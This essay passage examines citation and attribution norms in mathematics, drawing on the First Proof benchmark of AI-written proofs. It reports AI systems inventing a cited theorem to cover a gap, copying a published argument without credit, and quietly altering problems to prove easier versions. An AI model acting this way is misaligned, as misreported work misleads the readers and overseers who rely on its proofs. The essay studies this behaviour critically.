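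Races can also lower the quality of the work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, says the race to publish first does this in science, although its claim isn't specifically about mathematics. A mathematician in a hurry might announce a theorem before the proof is ready, and competitors might then give up on a problem that is still open.

A more awkward objection is that the rewards that encourage publishing also encourage selective citing. The author who proved the result about tame graphs learned of Petrov's paper only after finishing, and would get more credit by not citing it, but readers would then miss a second proof. The same rewards give cliques a reason to pad their reference lists. Rubin and Schneider (2020), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, emphasise that credit comes from individual scientists acting on their own beliefs about who was first. Authors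 can influence those beliefs by choosing what to cite. None of these works measures whether, in mathematics, the incentive to publish outweighs the incentive to cite selectively.

### The Leiden Declaration

More than 4,400 people have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* of June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. When Leiden University (2026) announced the declaration, it asked who is responsible for errors in an AI proof, who gets credit for correct results, and how to tell a new proof from an unattributed reworking of an old one.

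The working group that wrote the Declaration pairs credit for discovering a result with responsibility for its correctness. Language models make it easier to separate the two, because someone who publishes a model's proof can check it and answer for it without having discovered it. The working group says both should stay with humans. Human authors alone must answer for the correctness of a paper and for the completeness and accuracy of its citations.

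This makes it clearer whom to blame than whom to credit. If a model found the proof, it seems odd to credit its user as the discoverer. The working group points out that AI can obscure the collective human labour behind a result, which suggests that some of the credit belongs to the people whose papers the model learned from, but its output often doesn't name them. The Declaration lists this as a threat, saying that models trained on published work frequently "do not properly cite the human works they synthesize". It gives no figures for how often this happens, though GPT-5's apparent reproduction of Alon's proof would be an example.

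If authors have searched for their sources and still can't attribute a result satisfactorily, the working group wants them to say so in the paper. For instance, before Guruswami and Gopalan learned of Alon's paper, they could have written that GPT-5 had supplied half of their result and that they couldn't tell where the argument came from.

That sentence would give nobody any credit, but readers would learn from it that an earlier proof may exist and that, if they find one, they shouldn't treat GPT-5's proof as independent confirmation. So a paper can contain information about provenance without any attribution. The weakness of the recommendation is that a lazy author can write the sentence without doing the search, and readers can't easily tell.

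### The American and European codes

The American Mathematical Society's ethical guidelines (2005, revised 2019 and 2022) give two reasons why correct attribution is essential. Attribution gives credit, which encourages creativity by benefiting people whose careers may depend on recognition. It also records provenance, so the community knows when, where and sometimes how ideas entered "the chain of mathematical thought".

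The European code gives less space to reasons and more to procedures. The sorting below is a judgement about what each clause mainly does, since neither society classifies its rules this way.

| Clause | Society | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| Offer authorship to everyone who contributed significantly | American | Credit |
| Don't manipulate references to influence citation counts | European | Credit |
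| Publish submission dates, which matter in priority disputes | European | Credit |
| Disclose the use of AI in creating content | European | Provenance |
| Correct or withdraw erroneous work | American | Provenance |
| Seek to determine whether results are new, and attribute earlier work | European | Both |
| Acknowledge unpublished material, websites and announced results | American | Both |
| Publish a correction when an attribution is wrong | European | Both |

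The American Mathematical Society asks mathematicians to acknowledge even unpublished material because knowing whether something is true or false is valuable, however one learns it. A mathematician who hears that a conjecture is false can stop trying to prove it, and so owes something to whoever passed on the news. Acknowledging that conversation also gives readers somewhere to look for the counterexample.

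Under the European code, a journal should respond to an author who reports an incorrect attribution in a published article as it would to one who reports an incorrect theorem, with a correction or retraction. This might seem excessive if the wrong name only misplaces credit. It makes more sense if the error also sends readers to the wrong paper, but the code doesn't distinguish the two cases.

Both societies also try to limit the harm from races. Under the American guidelines, authors must publish full details of an announced result without unreasonable delay, and under the European code, they should not claim a theorem unless they believe they can do so. The stated concern is that a premature claim could discourage other people working on the problem. These rules mainly protect the chance that somebody will find a proof, rather than credit or provenance.

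Neither society wants a source for everything. The European Mathematical Society's ethics committee accepts that detailed attribution of standard results is not always possible or desirable, and mathematicians habitually use famous theorems without references. The committee also says that plagiarism normally requires deliberately presenting somebody else's work as one's own, and the American Mathematical Society defines it as doing so knowingly.

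These definitions leave a gap when a model reproduces an argument and its user believes it is new. The user hasn't plagiarised anything, but the reader has lost the link to the earlier proof and the original author has lost the credit. The American guidelines narrow the gap by not allowing anyone to claim independence on the grounds that they didn't know of widely disseminated results. The European code requires a careful search beforehand and a timely correction afterwards. These duties are easier to justify by what readers need than by anyone's guilt, because they apply even to an author who didn't knowingly copy anything. The American society admits that it cannot enforce its guidelines, and the European one relies on moral pressure from other mathematicians.

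## Whether citing well is part of mathematical competence

The American and European codes tell mathematicians how to cite, but a rule can bind the people who take part in an activity without being part of the activity. A constitutive norm is a rule that someone must follow to do the activity properly, such as the chess rule that rooks don't move diagonally. The rule that players shake hands before a game is merely social, since a player who refuses is rude but still playing chess.

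A norm can be important without being constitutive. A tournament might expel a player for insulting an opponent but only make a player take back an illegal move, so a harsh penalty doesn't show that a norm is constitutive. Chess also takes skill that no norm requires. A player who doesn't know the standard openings breaks no rule, but will tend to lose to players who do.

Citing well can involve supporting a step in a proof, knowing the related work and naming a source. Supporting its steps is most of what a proof does, so citing for that purpose seems to be part of doing mathematics at all. Knowing related work is more like knowing chess openings, which helps someone play well but isn't needed to play. Naming a source looks like etiquette, at least if names only assign credit.

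An author can support a step without naming anyone, as Euclid does in the *Elements*, where proofs rest on numbered propositions and postulates. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models proved Euclid's propositions and listed every earlier result they used. The researchers compared each list with the one in Thomas Heath's edition by dividing the number of results on both lists by the number on at least one. If a model used two propositions and a postulate, and Heath cited only those two propositions, the similarity would be 2/3. An AI judge then sorted the proofs into categories, including proofs that follow Heath's path but cite in more or less detail, valid proofs by a different route, and proofs with a logical defect. This seems the right way to judge citations, because a proof needs results that support its steps, and they needn't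 be the ones Heath chose.

### First Proof's second batch

In First Proof, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved themselves but not published. The first round, in February 2026, was open to anyone, and nobody formally graded the answers. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some of the answers nearly impossible to check. They ran the second round themselves, and Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) reported the results that June in *First Proof Second Batch*.

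The round had ten problems from different fields, each with a human proof of at most eight pages that had never appeared online. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several models, under an arrangement that stopped the companies from keeping the data. None of the models solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. They dropped another, at its author's request, because a model's search had found a reference from which the answer followed quickly.

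They tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three "harnesses", programs that call a model many times and check or combine its outputs. ProofCouncil, from a team mostly at ETH Zürich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the four systems had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil returned nothing for problem 6 because of errors on OpenAI's end, which left 39 solutions.

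Thirty expert referees graded the 39 solutions, two or three to a solution, without knowing which system had produced which. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers asked them to weigh correctness most heavily and also to comment on attribution and citations. A correct and comprehensible solution was to receive at least "minor revisions", however bad its citations. Seventeen solutions passed, meaning the editors judged them flawless or in need of only minor revisions, and these covered seven of the ten problems.

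Abouzaid and colleagues also tabulate the citation problems that the referees found. Their table marks 23 of the 39 solutions, 11 for leaving out a relevant work, 8 for a wrong citation, and 4 for both. It appears to leave submission 4C blank, although they report an invented theorem there in the text, so 24 of 39 (62%) is a fairer count. (The number gives the problem, and the letter gives the system: A for ProofCouncil, B for UCLA, C for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and D for Momus.) The true figure may be higher, because they also criticise how 7B cites two textbooks and how 2D applies a published theorem to maps it doesn't cover, and the table doesn't seem to mark either problem.

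Comparing the citation problems with the editors' decisions gives the following counts, with 4C included.

| Citation problem | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| Missing only | 8 | 3 |
| Wrong only | 1 | 8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| None marked | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 17 | 22 |

Most solutions that only omitted citations passed, but only 3 of the 13 with a wrong citation did. The grading rule partly explains why omissions did so little damage, but it also protected correct solutions with wrong citations. The most likely reason so few solutions with a wrong citation passed is that a wrong citation often leaves a gap in the proof. The numbers are small, though, and a system attempting a problem too hard for it may cite badly and also fail for other reasons.

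A wrong citation can be harmless, as in Submission 2C, which credits a smooth version of a construction to Michael Sadowsky, whose version was less smooth. Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver published a smooth one in 1977, so changing the reference repairs the argument. The referees chose not to lower the grade for the error.

### A theorem that Guth had not published

Problem 4, from Larry Guth of MIT, is to prove an inequality about maps from one four-dimensional box to another that don't increase areas. Submission 4C states a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially the inequality itself, attributes it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, and trivially derives the answer from it. Guth's paper contains no such statement. All three referees noticed this, and the editors rejected the solution.

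The attribution was more or less right. Guth explains that the result comes from a paper he worked on as a postdoc and never published, so the theorem was his. Only the reference to where it appeared was false, but that made the solution worthless. If Proposition 9.1 had really contained the theorem, the same text would have been a complete answer, though the organisers would presumably have dropped the problem. Whether 4C proved anything depended on what Guth's earlier paper contained, not on whose name stood beside the theorem. This is what we should expect if proving a result requires supporting each step but doesn't require naming a source.

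Wrong citations left less obvious gaps in other solutions:

- Submission 5C needed a statement to hold at every starting point, but cited a result that gives it only at almost every point, which allows a set of exceptions with probability zero. The exceptions were the whole difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have trouble spotting this.
- Submission 8A relied on a "fact" for which it gave two sources. One proves a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees think the fact is probably true, but that proving it would take substantial work.
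- Submission 3C cited sources for a lemma that none of them contains. Even a slightly weaker version of the lemma is a form of a conjecture that nobody has proved.

In each of these solutions, the bad citation replaces the hardest part of the proof. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that the systems often wrote out routine steps meticulously and glossed over the difficult ones. While building QED, their system for writing and checking proofs, An and colleagues likewise found that models would cover the hard parts with phrases like "clearly". A citation can hide a gap better than "clearly" does, because a reader has to open the cited paper to discover the gap.

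### A conjecture that ProofCouncil missed

Submission 3A, from ProofCouncil, has no false step, but it does not connect to earlier work. In Problem 3, non-negative weights $w_1, \ldots, w_m$ sum to 1. We toss a coin for each weight, with probability $p$ of heads, and add up the weights whose coins land heads. The task is to find the values of $p$ for which this total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$, whatever the weights are.

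It doesn't for $p = 0.4$. With three equal weights, the total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the probability of that is

$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352.$$

The same three weights rule out every $p$ between $1/3$ and $1/2$, and two equal weights rule out every $p$ between $1/2$ and 1. The difficult range is $p \leq 1/3$.

The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, made progress there by connecting the question to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, which is almost 40 years old. It states that if $n \geq 4k$ and $n$ real numbers have a nonnegative sum, then at least $\binom{n-1}{k-1}$ of the groups of $k$ numbers also have a nonnegative sum. For $n = 8$ and $k = 2$, this means at least 7 pairs. One 7 and seven copies of $-1$ give exactly 7, since only the pairs that contain the 7 qualify. Alexey Pokrovskiy has proved a weak form of the conjecture, from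 which Milojević and Sudakov deduced the coin inequality for every $p \leq 10^{-46}$.

Submission 3A proves the inequality for $p = 1/k$, and also for $p = 2/k$ with $k \geq 6$, which appears to be new. Its main tool is a criterion about colourings that becomes an instance of the conjecture after a trivial rescaling, but the submission does not mention this. With that connection, it could have used Pokrovskiy's theorem to cover all values of $p$ up to $10^{-46}$, including those, such as $3/10^{50}$, that are neither $1/k$ nor $2/k$. The three referees judged the mathematics correct and novel, and recommended minor revisions.

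ProofCouncil broke no constitutive norm here, because every step has support. It also broke no social norm by not crediting Pokrovskiy, since it hadn't used his theorem, though the referees did complain about other missing citations. But not knowing the theorem left its answer incomplete. This kind of ignorance makes someone worse at mathematics itself, and the strong credit thesis can't account for that.

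Informal estimates suggest how much such knowledge can matter. Richard Schwartz of Brown University, who set problem 2, thought a good graduate student who knew his earlier paper could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. Problem 1 took its contributors several days, but a referee thought an expert who knew certain recent papers could solve it in a few hours. Schwartz was judging the value of his own paper, but these guesses come from people who know the problems well.

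### Schwartz's argument without his name

Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands. If we give a strip of paper a half twist and join its ends, how short can the strip be compared with its width? The question had been open for almost 50 years when Schwartz proved, in a paper published in 2025, that the length must be more than $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$ times the width. For First Proof he replaced the smooth paper with a surface made of flat triangles, and changed what the map may do to distances, so that an AI system couldn't just quote his theorem. He expected it either to find its own proof, or to recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its argument.

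ProofCouncil's solution, 2A, translates the argument. The first half follows Schwartz's paper line by line in places and keeps his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H. It never cites him. Abouzaid and colleagues say a journal would probably reject a human author's paper immediately for this, but 2A received "minor revisions" under First Proof's rules.

Both judgements make sense. The referees were mainly grading a proof, and the proof is correct. A journal also judges the author's conduct, and mathematicians punish plagiarism severely, so the likely rejection doesn't show that naming a source is part of proving theorems. First Proof's grade doesn't show that it isn't, because the organisers decided in advance that bad citations couldn't fail a correct solution. The referees' ability to follow and confirm the proof without Schwartz's name is better evidence that it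 isn't.

They could do so partly because they knew Schwartz's paper, and one reviewer of UCLA's solution to the same problem, 2B, was evidently Schwartz himself. 2B also keeps his labels. It cites older papers by Sadowsky and Walter Wunderlich but not Schwartz's, an omission the reviewer called "pretty shocking". The second half of 2A contains a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees, but a reader who didn't know Schwartz's paper couldn't tell that this part was original and the first half wasn't. A reference would have separated the two, even if it gave only a number and not a name.

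Saying what is new seems to be an essential part of publishing research, and naming the person who did the rest is a further duty. A research paper presents its contents as a contribution to what mathematicians already know, so a paper that presents Schwartz's argument as new misreports its own contribution. One could reasonably conclude that naming sources is also essential to publishing research, even if it isn't essential to proving. But the paper could correct the misreport by saying only that the first half was already known. That would be accurate, though it would be unfair to Schwartz, who would get no credit.

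An omitted reference can also make a proof harder to check. Submission 9A calls several results "standard" when they come from recent papers. Its bibliography lists the right papers, but the text doesn't connect them to the claims. The referees judged the solution correct but said the missing connections made it harder to check.

### Proving theorems and citing badly

Mehtaab Sawhney, who had found the 2003 solution to Erdős problem 339 and was by then at OpenAI, supplied the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with instructions to give complete proofs or "careful citations for all intermediate statements" and to follow the prevailing standards of scholarship in mathematics. Five of the model's ten solutions passed. Counting 4C, nine of the ten had citation problems, including four of the five that passed. So a system can prove research-level theorems and still cite badly, even when users ask it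 to cite carefully.

If a system proves theorems but cites badly, we can't infer that citing is no part of mathematical competence. Some people prove excellent theorems but write unreadable papers, and we don't conclude that explaining is no part of being a good mathematician. The inference is stronger for citations that name a result's source, because systems that failed to name Schwartz still proved his bound correctly in a new setting. It doesn't extend to citations that support a step in a proof, because most solutions that failed to support a step didn't prove their theorems.

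The results also don't show that AI systems cite worse than people do, because nobody asked thirty experts to look for missing references in a comparable set of human drafts. The contributors' own solutions aren't comparable, since a referee checked them before the test and some contributors then revised them.

The third round took place in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), about thirty referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved seven of the ten new problems and that a new version of ProofCouncil, built mainly on Astra, had solved nine. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, so at least three of Astra's correct solutions and at least two of ProofCouncil's had inadequate citations.

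The organisers say that leading models now cite the literature substantially better. That is plausible, but the two rounds used different problems and scored citations differently, so we can't measure the improvement by comparing four good solutions in October with one in June.

### Why capable systems cite badly

One explanation is that training rewards correct answers and not attribution. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and its developers adjust it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An and colleagues list this among the methods behind recent progress in mathematical reasoning, and point out that the usual benchmarks consist of problems with known solutions. Correct answers are easier to reward because a program can compare a final answer with a known one, while finding out whether a proof should have mentioned Schwartz requires a person or model that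 knows his paper.

The eight solutions that passed and whose only citation faults were omissions fit this explanation well. The invented theorem in 4C fits less well, because a reward for correct proofs should discourage a proof that assumes its conclusion, unless the grader can't detect the assumption. The main weakness is that we are guessing about the training. First Proof published the systems' logs and the harness code, but not how OpenAI or Google trained the models.

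Another explanation is that a model has no access to its own sources. It may learn an argument in training without any record of which paper the argument came from, as seems to have happened with Noga Alon's proof. If a reader asks for a citation, the model can only reconstruct one that seems likely. This would explain both omitted and invented citations. Submission 10D got a definition wrong and supported it with a paper older than the definition. A referee thought the model had trouble "determining and accessing the correct references".

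But several systems had the right source and didn't connect it to the argument. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 2 cites Schwartz only as background for its second half, though its first half follows him closely. Submission 9A lists the right papers but never refers to them where it uses them. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra ran with web search on in the third round, and six of its ten solutions still had inadequate citations. Searching the web doesn't show where a model learned something, but it could have helped to find the papers a referee would expect to see.

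Anyone could test this explanation directly for 2A, because the second round's systems could fetch papers while they worked and the logs are public. If the logs record ProofCouncil opening Schwartz's paper, the system had access to its source and still didn't name it. If they don't, it probably learned the argument in training and may have had no record of the source.

Another explanation is that the systems don't check their citations well enough. The second round offers a rough test, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro ran alone and was also the main model in two harnesses that tried to check citations, ProofCouncil and UCLA's. Alone, it had wrong citations in seven of ten solutions, counting 4C. ProofCouncil had them in two of nine, and UCLA's harness in two of ten, or three counting 7B. But each of the three systems left out relevant work in four solutions.

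It makes sense that checking would help with one problem and not the other. A checker can compare each listed citation with its source, but Schwartz's paper wasn't on the list. To notice the omission, the checker would have had to recognise his argument, which is closer to the skill that 3A lacked. We shouldn't rely too heavily on these numbers, because the harnesses do many things besides checking citations, different referees read different solutions, and a harness could avoid wrong citations by proving more of its lemmas itself.

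The October results also suggest that a harness helps, since ProofCouncil cited adequately in seven solutions and Astra in four. But ProofCouncil called models from Anthropic and Google as well as OpenAI's, so the difference isn't purely due to checking. ProofCouncil's run also cost much more, \$1,888 compared with \$36 for Astra's, although most of the extra money presumably went into finding better proofs.

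An and colleagues give two reasons why a system's checks can fail. A model that checks its own proof tends to accept it, because it has the same habits of reasoning that produced the mistake. A single checker that has to look at citations, logic and the wording of the problem all at once tends to miss critical errors. QED therefore has separate, more specialised checkers.

Of the three explanations, weak checking seems to have the best evidence, at least for wrong citations. It can't be the whole explanation, because the mistakes that checking fails to catch must have another cause. For missing citations, the evidence doesn't clearly favour either of the other two explanations.

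### What a system is optimised to do

These systems may be optimised to produce proofs that look right, or to solve problems and ignore credit. Terence Tao describes language models as optimising for the appearance of a satisfactory output, which would fit the confident reference to a numbered proposition in 4C. An and colleagues saw models change a problem without flagging it, for instance by adding an assumption, and then prove the easier version. They similarly interpret this as satisfying the checker instead of the person who asked.

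First Proof's results don't settle the matter, because different kinds of training could lead to the same behaviour. A model might omit Schwartz's name because its training never rewarded attribution, or because it was rewarded for attribution but learned to provide it only when given a paper. It might also have learned the habit from human papers, which regularly call things standard without giving a source. Even a full description of OpenAI's training would leave some doubt, because what a model learns can differ from what its developer rewards.

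The behaviour also depends on the system built around the model. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone invented a theorem and claimed a complete proof. ProofCouncil, which used mainly the same model, made real progress on the problem and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. That admission would need explaining if the model were simply optimised to look successful. In the third round, the organisers gave negative scores for wrong answers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using a set of instructions from the company called Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems. A developer can get that kind of caution without retraining the model, by changing its instructions, and perhaps could get better citations in the same way.

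To find out what the training contributes, a company could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one is rewarded for correct attribution, and give both the same problems without a harness. If only the rewarded copy cited Schwartz, that would be good evidence for the training explanation. If both left him out, it would probably be because neither could tell where its argument came from.
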